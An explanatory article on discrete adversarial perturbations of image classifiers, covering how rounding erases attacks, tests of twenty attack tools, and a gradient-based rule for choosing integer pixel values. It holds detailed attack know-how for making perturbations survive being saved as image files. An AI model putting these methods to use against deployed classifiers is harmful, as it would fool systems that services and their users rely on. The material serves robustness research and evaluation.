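# Gradient-based approximations for discrete adversarial perturbations of images and their accuracy

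## What is a discrete adversarial perturbation, and what can a gradient say about it?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to see, that makes a classifier assign the image to the wrong class. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "zebra" or "school bus". A discrete adversarial perturbation changes every pixel value by a whole number of levels, so the altered picture can still be stored in an ordinary image file. Most published attacks drop this condition and treat the image as a list of real numbers, because an attacker can then follow a gradient in steps of any size. With whole numbers, the attacker has to choose from an enormous set of separate candidates, and the gradient is only an approximate guide to which of them are useful.

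### From the file to the classifier

A colour image file holds three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each number is a whole number from 0 to 255, which gives 256 levels. Each of these numbers is called a *pixel value*, and *n* is the number of pixel values in an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has *n* = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. An *integer image* is an image whose pixel values are all whole numbers from 0 to 255.

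Many networks handle numbers in that range badly, so the classifier rescales them first. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, describe a classifier as a normaliser, which turns the integer image into real numbers, followed by a network that classifies the result. A typical normaliser divides by 255, so that 100 becomes about 0.392 and 101 becomes about 0.396. The software stores these as floating-point numbers ("floats"), but only 256 of the numbers from 0 to 1 can come from a file. An input of 0.394 would need a pixel value of 100.47, which an 8-bit file cannot store. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already noted that 8-bit images discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range. An attacker who has to supply a file can therefore change a pixel value only by whole numbers, for example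 from 100 to 99 or 101.

### What the attacker knows and wants

These attacks are white-box. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, define the white-box setting as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its type, architecture and the values of all its trained parameters. This is a strong assumption, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defend it as realistic because an attacker without access can often train a substitute model, attack it, and use the result against the real target.

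For every image the classifier outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The *classification loss* compares two of these scores:

$$L(x) = p_{\text{true}}(x) - p_{\text{rival}}(x)$$

The first term is the predicted probability of the correct class, and the second is that of the class the attack aims at. If a classifier gives a photograph of a zebra 0.62 for "zebra" and 0.31 for "horse", the loss is 0.31. Once the loss falls below zero, "horse" outscores "zebra" and the classifier has misclassified the image. A positive loss does not guarantee a correct answer, because a third class may outscore both. Other attacks use log probabilities, or the raw scores from which the network computes the probabilities, but the sign of the difference means the same thing.

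The gradient of this loss is a list of *n* numbers, one per pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel value increases. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute all 150,528 numbers together by backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, estimate that this takes roughly twice as much computation as classifying the image once.

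The attacker also wants the change to be small, and researchers measure its size in three main ways. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm, L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The count, L0, is the number of places changed; Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, while some other attackers count each colour channel separately. These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Raising every pixel value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one level gives a Euclidean norm of 388, a maximum of 1 and a count of 150,528 pixel values, whereas raising a single pixel value by 100 levels gives 100, 100 and 1. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

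*Distortion* means the Euclidean norm of the perturbation, in pixel levels, unless stated otherwise. Bonnet and colleagues divide it by the square root of *n* to normalize for image size, and *d* denotes the result. For the first perturbation above, *d* is 1, and for the second it is about 0.26.

### The first-order approximation

A gradient measures how the loss changes in the immediate neighborhood of one image. To estimate the loss at a different image from this gradient, the attacker has to assume that the loss changes linearly between the two images. This assumption is called the first-order approximation.

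An invented classifier takes a single pixel value as input, currently 100. The loss there is 0.30 and its slope is −0.08 per level, so the linear prediction for a move of *k* levels is 0.30 − 0.08*k*. The prediction is 0.22 at 101 and first falls below zero at 104, where it is −0.02. If the true loss curves slightly and is 0.30 − 0.08*k* + 0.005*k*², its value at 101 is 0.225, close to the prediction. At 104 the true loss is 0.06, so the classifier is still correct, and the loss does not fall below zero until 107. The prediction's error is 0.005*k*², so it is sixteen times as large for a move of four levels as for a move of one.

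With *n* pixel values the approximation has the same form. If *q* is the displacement from an image *x* and *g* is the gradient at *x*, then

$$L(x+q) \approx L(x) + g_1q_1 + g_2q_2 + \dots + g_nq_n$$

The right-hand side is the *linearised loss*. No term in it contains two pixel values, so an attacker who relies on it can choose each pixel value independently.

The sum also explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a perturbation's effect on a linear function grows with the number of inputs, while its maximum norm does not. If the gradient entries have an average size of 0.000005 per level, moving all 150,528 pixel values by one level, each in its harmful direction, lowers the linearised loss by 0.75. That would be more than enough to make most images adversarial. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly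 because they behave so much like linear functions.

### Three attacks that produce float perturbations

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows directly from that argument. Goodfellow and colleagues linearised the loss and found the perturbation that increases it most among those with a maximum norm of at most ε. This perturbation moves every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry, so it requires only one gradient computation. If ε is a whole number of levels, the result is already an integer image; otherwise, the attack yields floats. In their best-known demonstration, on the network GoogLeNet, ε corresponded to the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding.

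Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves the permitted region around the original image, the attack moves the result to the nearest permitted point. PGD usually starts from a random point in that region. Kurakin and colleagues note that this random start is the only difference between PGD and an earlier iterated version of FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes runs from 100,000 random starting points per image and suggests, based on how the results clustered, that a network that resists PGD should resist any attack that uses only gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. A Euclidean variant steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, so pixel values change by different fractions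 of a level.

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier give the answer the attacker wants. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant *c* times a loss that stays positive until the classifier gives that answer. If *c* is too small, the image is still classified correctly, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary, so the attack searches for the smallest *c* that succeeds. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of *c* per image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each. The attack is slow, but it finds much smaller perturbations than FGSM. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that their formulation ignores the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers, and that they rounded the result afterwards.

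### Does the attacker have to submit a file?

Discreteness would not matter if an attacker could feed floats directly to the network, and much of the literature proceeds as if this were possible. Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer-vision conferences and found that 88% produced arrays of real numbers that are not images.

Bonnet and colleagues single out for criticism the report by Kurakin and colleagues on the competition that Google Brain organised at NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference. The report describes a "digital attack" as one in which the adversary can "choose specific float32 values as input for the model", and gives the example of someone who uploads a PNG file designed to be read incorrectly. Bonnet and colleagues call this a misconception. An attacker can build a private copy of the classifier and feed it any numbers,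 but the classifier worth fooling is the deployed one, on a social network for instance, and it accepts image files. They add that an attacker who could inject arbitrary floats would have no reason to stay between 0 and 1, as every float attack does. A file that makes the decoder emit impossible pixel values is an attack on the decoding software, which is a different security problem. If float inputs were a real threat, the simplest defence would be to check whether the input values sit on the 256 permitted levels.

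The 2017 contest did not accept float submissions. Entrants submitted programs, and each attack program had to return an adversarial image as a PNG file for every image it received. The disputed sentence in this exchange defines a scenario and is not one of the contest's rules. A later contest explicitly required whole numbers from 0 to 255, according to *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019), a paper on one of the entries. The paper also reports that the method of converting floats to integers affected both the success rate and the distortion.

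Bonnet and colleagues are right about what an attacker can do to a deployed classifier, but float inputs are still useful for judging defences. Integer images are a subset of real-valued ones, so a classifier that withstands every real-valued perturbation up to some size also withstands every integer perturbation up to that size. However, a successful float attack does not show that an equally small integer attack exists. According to the theoretical analysis of Bu and colleagues, converting to integers affects 29 of 35 published attack methods.

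### Three uses of the word "quantisation"

*Quantisation* of an image is any rule that turns a real-valued image into an integer image. The obvious rule is to round each pixel value to the nearest whole number. Engineers also use the word for storing a network's weights (its trained parameters) in fewer bits to save memory and time, which changes the classifier rather than the image.

A third meaning appears in the literature on attacks. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (Liu and Tsang, 2020) replaces the signs that PGD uses with small integers that roughly preserve the relative sizes of the gradient entries. The method scales the gradient so that its largest entry equals a chosen integer, rounds every entry, and changes any entry smaller than 1 in magnitude to plus or minus 1. The resulting image need not have integer pixel levels. In the paper's example settings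 for handwritten digits, the step size is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.55 pixel levels.

### The discrete problem and its size

Write *x* for the original integer image and *e* for the final change. The discrete problem is then

$$\min_{e \in \mathbb{Z}^n} \|e\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+e \in \{0,\dots,255\}^n \ \text{ and } \ L(x+e) < 0$$

The problem is to find the smallest whole-number change to the pixel values that leaves a valid image and pushes the classification loss below zero. Each of the 150,528 pixel values has 256 possible levels, so there are 256^150,528, or 2^1,204,224, possible images.

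Bonnet and colleagues narrow the search by starting from the output of an ordinary attack, *x* + *u*, where *u* is the float perturbation. They allow each pixel value only the whole number just below its attacked value or the one just above. If the attack has moved a pixel value from 100 to 100.3, the options are 100 and 101. Choosing 100 gives a *quantisation displacement* *q* of −0.3 and no final change, while choosing 101 gives a displacement of 0.7 and a final change of one level. In general, the final change is *e* = *u* + *q*. The restriction may exclude the best integer image, and it still leaves two options for nearly every pixel value. For a 224 by 224 image that makes 2 to the power 150,528 candidates, a number with 45,314 digits. The exact loss depends on all the pixel values jointly, so in principle an attacker would have to run the classifier on every candidate to be sure of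 finding the best.

The linearised loss removes that obstacle, since one gradient, computed at the attacked image, is enough to predict the loss of every candidate. The predictions are not necessarily accurate. Quantisation moves each pixel value by less than one level, but across 150,528 values these changes can add up to a Euclidean distance of almost 388 levels from the point where the attacker computed the gradient.

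## What does rounding do to an adversarial perturbation?

The simplest way to turn an attacked image into an integer image is to round it. The original image already consists of whole numbers, so rounding the attacked image is the same as rounding the perturbation. A change of 0.7 of a level becomes a full level, and a change of 0.3 disappears. Rounding moves no pixel value by more than half a level, but it still erases most of the changes made by the better attacks, because most of those changes are smaller than half a level.

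### The high-resolution formula

Signal engineers usually treat rounding error as random noise. If a signal ranges over many levels, the part after the decimal point is about equally likely to take any value. The error is then uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and independent of the signal, with a mean of zero and a mean square of 1/12. Bonnet and colleagues apply this model to a float perturbation *u* of Euclidean norm ρ. The expected squared distortion after rounding is

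$$E\|u+q\|^2 = \sum_j E\left(u_j^2 + q_j^2 + 2u_jq_j\right) = \rho^2 + \frac{n}{12}$$

The cross term vanishes because the rounding error averages to zero for any perturbation. According to this formula, rounding adds the same amount of squared distortion to every attack. The effect is small for an attack with a root-mean-square change of five levels, where *d* rises from 5 to 5.008.

The formula fails for weak perturbations because the rounding error is no longer independent of the perturbation. If every change is smaller than half a level, rounding restores the original image exactly. The displacement *q* is then −*u*, so the cross terms add up to −2ρ² and the final distortion is zero, but the formula predicts more than *n*/12.

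### How many changes survive

For a more careful estimate, Bonnet and colleagues treat the float perturbation as a random point on a sphere of radius ρ in *n* dimensions, with every point equally likely. A pixel value ends up at least ℓ levels from where it began if its change before rounding was at least ℓ − 0.5 in size. The points that meet this condition form two opposite caps on the sphere, centred on the axis for that pixel value, and the probability is the caps' share of the whole surface. The exact expression uses the regularised incomplete beta function *I*:

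$$P(|e_j| \ge \ell) = 1 - I_{c^2}\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{n-1}{2}\right), \qquad c = \frac{\ell - 0.5}{\rho}$$

If *c* exceeds 1, the probability is zero.

With as many dimensions as an image has, each coordinate of such a point follows almost exactly a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = ρ/√*n*. This σ is simply the *d* of the perturbation before rounding. A change survives if it exceeds half a level in either direction, so

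$$P(\text{survives}) \approx 2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{0.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The published article prints the approximation as 2Φ(√*n* *c*/2). This appears to be a slip, because a positive argument makes the "probability" larger than one. The corrected form also reproduces the crossover that the article reports, described below.

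The expected squared distortion per pixel value follows by adding up the levels:

$$E(e_j^2) = \sum_{\ell \ge 1} (2\ell - 1)\,P(|e_j| \ge \ell)$$

For small σ, only the first term matters, since hardly any change reaches 1.5 levels. The squared *d* after rounding is then the share of pixel values whose change does not round to zero.

A small extension of the model shows how rounding changes the attack's effect as well as its size. If the perturbation points straight down the gradient, as a single Euclidean PGD step does, the share of its effect on the linearised loss that remains after rounding is (2/σ)φ(0.5/σ), plus further terms that matter only for larger σ. Here φ is the normal density. The table gives both results for a 224 by 224 colour image.

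| σ (*d* before rounding) | Pixel values that survive | Number that survive | *d* after rounding | *d* from the high-resolution formula | Linearised effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006% | 0.09 | 0.0008 | 0.31 | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 1,869 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | about 14,400 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 32% | about 47,800 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 99% |

At σ = 0.1, a change must be at least five standard deviations from zero to survive rounding, so about eleven in twelve attacked images would be identical to their originals. At σ = 0.2, rounding removes 98.8% of the changes, and the nearly two thousand pixel values that remain altered each differ from the original by a full level. By σ = 0.5, the high-resolution formula is nearly correct.

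As σ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, rounding switches from reducing the distortion to increasing it. Rounding sets every change *u* smaller than half a level to zero, which removes *u*² from the squared distortion. It turns a change of between half a level and one and a half levels into a full level, which usually increases its square. The two effects balance at σ of about 0.29, or ρ²/*n* of about 0.083. Bonnet and colleagues put the crossover at ρ²/*n* = 0.08 for images of 299 by 299 pixels, and image size barely affects it as long as *n* is large. Just above the crossover, at σ = 0.3, the rounded image is slightly more distorted than the float version, yet rounding has removed a third of the linearised effect.

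These figures are only a guide, because real perturbations are not random points on a sphere. An attack that changes only 1% of the pixel values, each by exactly one level, also has a *d* of 0.1, but rounding does not alter it. The effect of rounding depends on how the attack distributes its changes. Attacks that minimise the Euclidean norm tend to spread them thinly because the norm penalises large individual changes.

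### FGSM, the extreme case

FGSM uses the same step ε everywhere, so rounding removes either all of its changes or none. If ε is below half a level, rounding restores the original image. If ε is between half a level and one level, rounding increases every change to a full level. With ε = 0.6, for example, *d* rises from 0.6 to 1 and the squared distortion almost triples. Bonnet and colleagues write the squared distortion after rounding as *n* times the square of the rounded step, so it increases in jumps as ε grows, whereas the high-resolution formula gives a smooth curve.

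Their experiment shows the same jump. They attacked ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and kept the smallest successful ε for each image. The share of images that FGSM could turn adversarial rose steadily with distortion when pixel values were floats, but with rounding it stayed close to zero until *d* was almost 1 and then jumped to nearly 100%. The few successes just below 1 came from images with pixel values already at 0 or 255, which cannot move outside that range. Rounding also made the stronger attacks in the comparison, including Euclidean PGD and the attack of Carlini and Wagner, much less effective, because their perturbations were too small to survive it.

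### Tests of twenty attack tools

Of the 35 methods that Bu and colleagues analysed, 25 search for adversarial images and ten are verification methods, which try either to prove that no adversarial image exists near a given input or to produce one. Only the basic iterative method (BIM), an iterated FGSM with whole-level steps, was defined on integers from the start. Five of the other 34 took account of the conversion in some way, and Bu and colleagues count the remaining 29 as affected. Two of those 29 let the user choose a step size that avoids the problem, 23 have no such setting, and four use other attacks, so whether they avoid the problem depends on those attacks.

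The count of 29 therefore covers the methods that ignore the conversion, and it is an imperfect guide to which methods actually fail. Carlini and Wagner's attack is not among the 29 because it includes a rounding step, but its Euclidean version lost nine tenths of its successes when Bu and colleagues ran it with default settings. The two methods with a suitable step size are among the 29, yet neither lost any successes.

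In their practical tests, Bu and colleagues ran the official code of 20 open-source tools with its default parameters and converted the results to integers with each tool's own routine. The ImageNet tools attacked 100 photographs from 100 classes, all of which four common classifiers recognised correctly. The tools mostly attacked the networks that came with them. Some had a specified target class, while for others any misclassification counted as success. The rows below are therefore a poor ranking of the attacks, as Bu and colleagues warn. The useful comparison is between the two success rates in each row.

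| Tool | How it searches | Success with floats | Success as integer images | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | repeated FGSM steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MBIM | BIM with momentum | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| JSMA | alters a few selected pixel values at a time | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| GenAttack | genetic algorithm | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| L-BFGS | general-purpose optimiser | 100% | 77% | 23% |
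| NES-PGD | PGD with estimated gradients | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| DeepXplore | gradient-guided software testing | 65% | 28% | 57% |
| DBA | walks from another image towards the original | 100% | 28% | 72% |
| DeepFool | steps to the boundary of a linearised classifier | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Bandits | estimated gradients, designed to save queries | 94% | 11% | 88% |
| ZOO | Carlini and Wagner's attack with estimated gradients | 58% | 6% | 90% |
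| Carlini and Wagner, Euclidean version | optimiser with a weighted loss | 100% | 10% | 90% |

The other eight tools ran on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. FGSM and the verification tools DeepPoly and DeepGo lost between 0.03% and about 2% of their successes, and three more tools lost none. The verification tools Planet and MIPVerify lost 54% and 100%. Of all 20 tools, 14 lost some successes, eight lost more than half, and six lost more than 70%. These figures are shares of each tool's original successes, not percentage points. For example, DeepXplore's success rate fell by 37 percentage points, which was a loss of 57% of its original successes.

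A "complete" verifier is supposed to either prove that a classifier is safe or produce a genuine counterexample. If its counterexample is a real-valued image that becomes harmless once saved, the result doesn't show whether the classifier is safe on saved images. In the test, none of MIPVerify's counterexamples remained adversarial as integer images.

Bu and colleagues also found several complaints on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from users whose adversarial images had stopped working after being saved. Rounding had caused the failures, though the users wondered whether they had made a programming error.

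### Which tools could tuning repair?

Bu and colleagues then tried to fix the 14 affected tools by changing their settings without rewriting the code. They completely fixed only FGSM. Its default step on MNIST was 0.3 of the brightness range, or 76.5 levels, and changing it to exactly 76 levels removed the loss.

Three others improved, at a price:

- NES-PGD loses only one point to conversion with a fixed step of one level and a cap of ten. But its success with floats drops from 100% to 74%, and the average number of queries to the classifier rises from 12,470 to 214,552.
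- DBA starts from an image of another class and approaches the original. Stopping it after 1,000 steps instead of 5,000 raises its success as integer images from 28% to 51%, with almost 19 times the mean squared error. Fixing its step size as well brings it to 62%, and the error is then larger again by a factor of about 45.
- Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting that makes it continue until the wrong class leads by a margin. Raising it lifts success as integer images from 10% to 99%, with about four times the mean squared error.

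The other ten did not improve. Four are verification tools with no relevant setting. ZOO uses the same objective as Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it stopped finding adversarial images when its confidence was raised. GenAttack fell from 91% to 46% with a smaller cap and a fixed step setting. Bu and colleagues made DeepFool overshoot the boundary increasingly far, until the mean squared error had nearly tripled, but its success as integer images only went from 23% to 24%. This suggests that the size of the perturbation is not all that matters.

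A library's default settings can also make attacks fail after rounding. The original versions of BIM and MBIM lost no successes to rounding, but the versions in Foolbox, a widely used attack library, lost 90% of theirs in the 2019 tests. By default, Foolbox followed each successful attack with a binary search along the line back to the original image to find the exact point where the classifier changes its answer. This search replaces whole-level pixel changes with fractions of a level and leaves the image right at the boundary.

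### Was Carlini and Wagner's "slightly" wrong?

Bu and colleagues disagree with Carlini and Wagner about the effect of rounding, but by less than their statements suggest. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that rounding "will slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". Bu and colleagues cite this sentence as the view that their tests overturn, since the success rate fell from 100% to 10%. But Carlini and Wagner also said that their own attacks make such small changes that rounding can't be ignored. They counted a success only after conversion to integers, and used a greedy search to repair any failures. The 10% comes from the released code at its default settings, without that repair.

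Perturbation size explains much of the rest. Carlini and Wagner give FGSM with a step of 10% of the range, or 25.5 levels, as an example of an attack that rounding rarely harms. A change of half a level makes no practical difference to a step that large. Their own untargeted attack on ImageNet had an average norm of 0.32 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which for a 299 by 299 image is a *d* of about 0.16. Rounding would erase more than 99% of the changes in a random perturbation of that size.

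The confidence experiment is consistent with this. The three settings that Bu and colleagues tried had success rates of 10%, 99% and 100% after conversion. If the experiment's errors are on the same scale as the norms in Carlini and Wagner's paper, these settings correspond to a *d* of about 0.31, 0.62 and 0.91. In the sphere model, again with a perturbation that follows the gradient, about 71% of the linearised effect remains at 0.31 and practically all of it at 0.62.

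Even large perturbations can fail after rounding. On MNIST, the same tool's perturbations had a *d* of about 17 levels, deep in the high-resolution regime, but only 23% of the attacked images were still adversarial after rounding. The likely reason is that Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the perturbation, so it stops with the classification loss barely below zero and leaves almost no margin. Random rounding errors mostly cancel in the linearised loss, and their combined effect is tiny compared with that of the attack. But when the loss is almost exactly zero, even a tiny change can push it above zero, and the change is about as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. This alone would undo about half of an attack's successes. Rounding may have undone more here because even a strong perturbation contains many small changes, which rounding systematically erases.

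Bu and colleagues reduced the number of binary search steps from nine to three and started with a larger weight on the loss. With these changes, more of the MNIST attacks still worked after rounding (60%), at nearly the same distortion. A coarser search probably stops a little further beyond the decision boundary.

Bonnet and colleagues report the same effect on photographs. Four of their images, including a street sign, a baseball and a zebra, needed visible perturbations to fool an adversarially trained network. For those three, *d* was between 7 and 10 levels. Only the zebra was still adversarial after the images were saved as PNG files. Four worst cases can't give a success rate, but they show that rounding can undo even a large perturbation.

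Carlini and Wagner are right about attacks that change pixel values by several levels and cross the decision boundary by some margin, while Bu and colleagues are right about attacks that minimise the perturbation and stop at the boundary. Most attacks with very small reported distortions are of the second kind.

### Paying in distortion instead of success

An attacker whose rounded image fails can try again with a larger perturbation. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) compared attacks this way in *Walking on the Edge*. For attacks with a preset distortion, such as PGD, they tried several sizes on every image and kept the smallest one that worked. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, they chose the best-performing settings. Success rates on ImageNet then stayed high after rounding, but the attacks needed larger perturbations. With 100 gradient computations, rounding raised the average norm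 that Euclidean PGD needed from 1.11 to 1.85, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The average for Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 1.37 to 1.70. With the norm limited to 1, PGD succeeded on 61% of the images without rounding and on none with it.

In the same comparison on MNIST, rounding changed almost nothing. PGD needed a norm of 1.74 instead of 1.70, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 1.94 instead of 1.93. Rounding matters less here than on ImageNet because the images have far fewer pixel values. A norm of 1.7 is an average change of more than 15 levels over the 784 values of a digit, but only 0.84 of a level over the 268,203 values of an ImageNet photograph. The extra *n*/12 is also far smaller for the digit. Conclusions about rounding from small images therefore do not carry over to large ones.

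These MNIST figures seem to clash with the 23% that Bu and colleagues measured for Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same kind of image. One important difference is that Zhang and colleagues allowed the optimiser 20 steps for each of five weights, which they describe as putting the attack under stress. An attack that has not finished minimising is less likely to end exactly on the boundary. Zhang and colleagues also note that rounding sometimes returns an image to its true class when an iterative attack has stopped just beside the boundary.

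Zhang and colleagues extend the sphere model from the finished perturbation to the individual steps of an iterative attack. Suppose the attack rounds its image after every step. If the steps are too short, the rounded image does not change at all and the attack has wasted a gradient computation. For a 299 by 299 image they find that a step with a norm below 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.05 of a level per pixel value, almost always vanishes. (Their appendix prints the same faulty approximation as the later article by Bonnet and colleagues, with whom they share an author.)

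Nevertheless, rounding after every step gave less distortion than rounding once at the end. Their own attack, boundary projection, first crosses into the wrong class and then moves along the boundary to reduce the distortion. All versions of it succeeded on practically every ImageNet photograph. With 20 gradient computations, rounding only at the end gave an average norm of 1.44, rounding after each step gave 0.41, and adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding gave 0.35. With 100 computations, the first version barely improved, to 1.43, while the other two fell to 0.32 and 0.28. When the attack rounds before the final step, it can still use the next gradient to correct the error that rounding introduces.

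### What published success rates measure

The figures reported in an attack paper depend on whether its researchers rounded the images before evaluating the attack. In the review by Bonnet and colleagues, two of the three papers that clearly worked with quantised images attacked cameras in the physical world with printed stickers or patterns on a screen. The third introduced decoupling direction and norm (DDN), an attack that can round at every step, and its researchers compared it with attacks that could output floats. Almost none of the other papers used the word "quantization" or "discrete". The example images in those papers must have been rounded for printing, so nobody can be sure that the printed images would fool a model.

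The gap between float and integer success rates varies too much for a standard correction to work. It was zero for BIM in its original code and 90% for BIM in Foolbox. Bu and colleagues recommend measuring success on integer images, which takes one extra pass through the classifier per image.

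## How does a linearised loss turn the search into one decision per pixel value?

Rounding sets each pixel value using only the size of its change, regardless of how much that value affects the classifier. Bonnet and colleagues replaced rounding with a rule that also uses the gradient to place full-level changes where they lower the classification loss most for the distortion they add. The rule needs one gradient, one sort and a few extra runs of the classifier.

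### Two options for each value

The method post-processes the output of any white-box attack, whether or not the attack succeeded. It needs the original image, the attacked image, and the classifier's predictions and gradient.

The change *u* to each pixel value can be rounded up to ⌈*u*⌉ or down to ⌊*u*⌋. For example, a change of −0.3 becomes either 0 or −1. If *u* is already whole, there is nothing to decide. Otherwise ⌊*u*⌋ is one less than ⌈*u*⌉, so ⌈*u*⌉ is enough to describe both options.

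Bonnet and colleagues choose the rival class once, at the attacked image, as the most probable class other than the true one. This is the class the attack was pushing the image towards, whether or not it succeeded. Fixing the rival in advance has a small drawback. If a third class overtakes the true one during quantisation, the classifier is already wrong, but the loss between the true class and the rival may still be positive, so the method keeps adding distortion that the attacker does not need.

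### A price on the loss

The discrete problem asks for the smallest distortion with a loss below zero. That condition ties all the pixel values together, because whether one of them can safely return to its original level depends on what happens to the others. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, a follow-up on making perturbations hard to detect, start from the condition and then replace it with a weighted sum. For squared distortion, the sum is

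$$\min_{q}\ \|u+q\|_2^2 + \lambda L(x+u+q)$$

The trade-off multiplier λ, a Lagrange multiplier, sets the weight of the loss relative to squared distortion. At λ = 0 only distortion counts, and as λ grows the loss dominates. The constant *c* in Carlini and Wagner's attack has the same role, but every new value of *c* requires another long optimisation.

The weighted sum alone doesn't make the search any shorter, because it still contains the exact loss. The saving comes from replacing the exact loss with the linearised loss at the attacked image, *L*(*x* + *u*) + Σ*g*ⱼ*q*ⱼ. The quantity to minimise becomes

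$$\lambda L(x+u) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[(u_j+q_j)^2 + \lambda g_j q_j\right]$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice. Each bracket contains a single pixel value, so an attacker can minimise the whole sum by minimising each bracket separately. This takes *n* comparisons between two numbers, instead of a search through 2ⁿ combinations.

This works because the squared Euclidean norm, like the linearised loss, has no term that contains two pixel values. A second-order approximation would follow the curvature of the loss more closely, but it would contain a term for every pair of pixel values, about 11.3 billion for a 224 by 224 colour image. The better option for one value would then depend on the options chosen for the others, so the search would again have to choose all the values jointly.

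The number of options per value is not essential. With more than two, each comparison simply has more entries.

### The rule for one pixel value

The upper option costs ⌈*u*⌉² + λ*g*(⌈*u*⌉ − *u*). The lower option costs (⌈*u*⌉ − 1)² + λ*g*(⌈*u*⌉ − 1 − *u*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2⌈*u*⌉ − 1 + λ*g*, and the upper option is at least as good when this is zero or less. The rule is therefore

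$$e_j = \begin{cases} \lceil u_j \rceil & \text{if } 1 - 2\lceil u_j \rceil \ge \lambda g_j \\ \lfloor u_j \rfloor & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fractional part of *u* cancels out, so it doesn't affect the decision. Changes of 0.05 and 0.95 get the same decision if their gradient entries are equal, although rounding would reduce the first to 0 and increase the second to 1. For changes smaller than one level, the attack determines only the direction of each change and the image at which to compute the gradient.

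When λ = 0, the rule rounds every change towards zero, which gives the smallest distortion that the two options allow. The result is never more distorted than the attacked image, but it is often useless, because the rule restores the original image if every change is smaller than one level.

When λ is infinite, distortion no longer counts and only the sign of the gradient entry *g* matters. The pixel value goes up if *g* is negative, because raising it lowers the loss, and goes down if *g* is positive. Where *g* is exactly zero, Bonnet and colleagues choose the low-distortion option. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the gradient to turn non-integer pixel values into integers, much as this rule does. The infinite-λ rule gives the lowest linearised loss available, but it accepts more distortion even for a tiny reduction in loss.

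Between these extremes, the decision depends on how the gradient entry compares with the added distortion. On a plot with *g* on the horizontal axis and ⌈*u*⌉ on the vertical axis, the boundary between "up" and "down" is a straight line through the point where *g* is zero and ⌈*u*⌉ is one half. The line is horizontal at λ = 0 and tilts towards the vertical as λ grows. Only pixel values in the two quadrants it sweeps through switch between "up" and "down" at some λ.

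The pixel values that never change option are those for which one option gives both less distortion and a lower linearised loss. Suppose an attack raised a pixel value by 0.6 of a level, but the gradient entry at the attacked image is positive, so raising the value further would increase the loss. Returning to the original level then reduces both the distortion and the linearised loss. In the experiments by Bonnet and colleagues, roughly a quarter of the pixel values were of this kind. For the remaining three quarters, which they call the set *J*, a lower loss requires more distortion.

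### The ratio at which a value changes option

For a pixel value in *J*, the low-distortion option is the one nearer to the original level, and the low-loss option is one level further away. Moving to the low-loss option adds |1 − 2⌈*u*⌉| to the squared distortion. This cost is 1 if the attack changed the value by less than one level, 3 if it changed it by between one and two levels, and 5 for between two and three. The move lowers the linearised loss by |*g*|. Dividing the cost by the reduction gives

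$$r_j = \frac{1 - 2\lceil u_j \rceil}{g_j}$$

which is positive for every value in *J*, since the numerator and the denominator have the same sign there. The ratio is the squared distortion that the attacker pays per unit of loss removed. As λ rises past *r*, the pixel value moves from its low-distortion option to its low-loss option, and it stays there for every larger λ.

Just after defining the ratio in equation 30, the published article states that a value takes the upper integer if *r* is greater than λ and the lower integer otherwise. This is correct only when *g* is positive. With *u* = 0.4 and *g* = −0.5, the ratio is 2. At λ = 1, the article's sentence would round the value up to 1, while the rule it comes from rounds it down to 0, because −1 is less than −0.5. A program that followed the sentence would move every value in *J* with a negative gradient entry away from the original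 at λ = 0, where distortion is supposed to be lowest. The corrected version matches the article's description of the method, in which distortion grows and the loss falls as λ increases.

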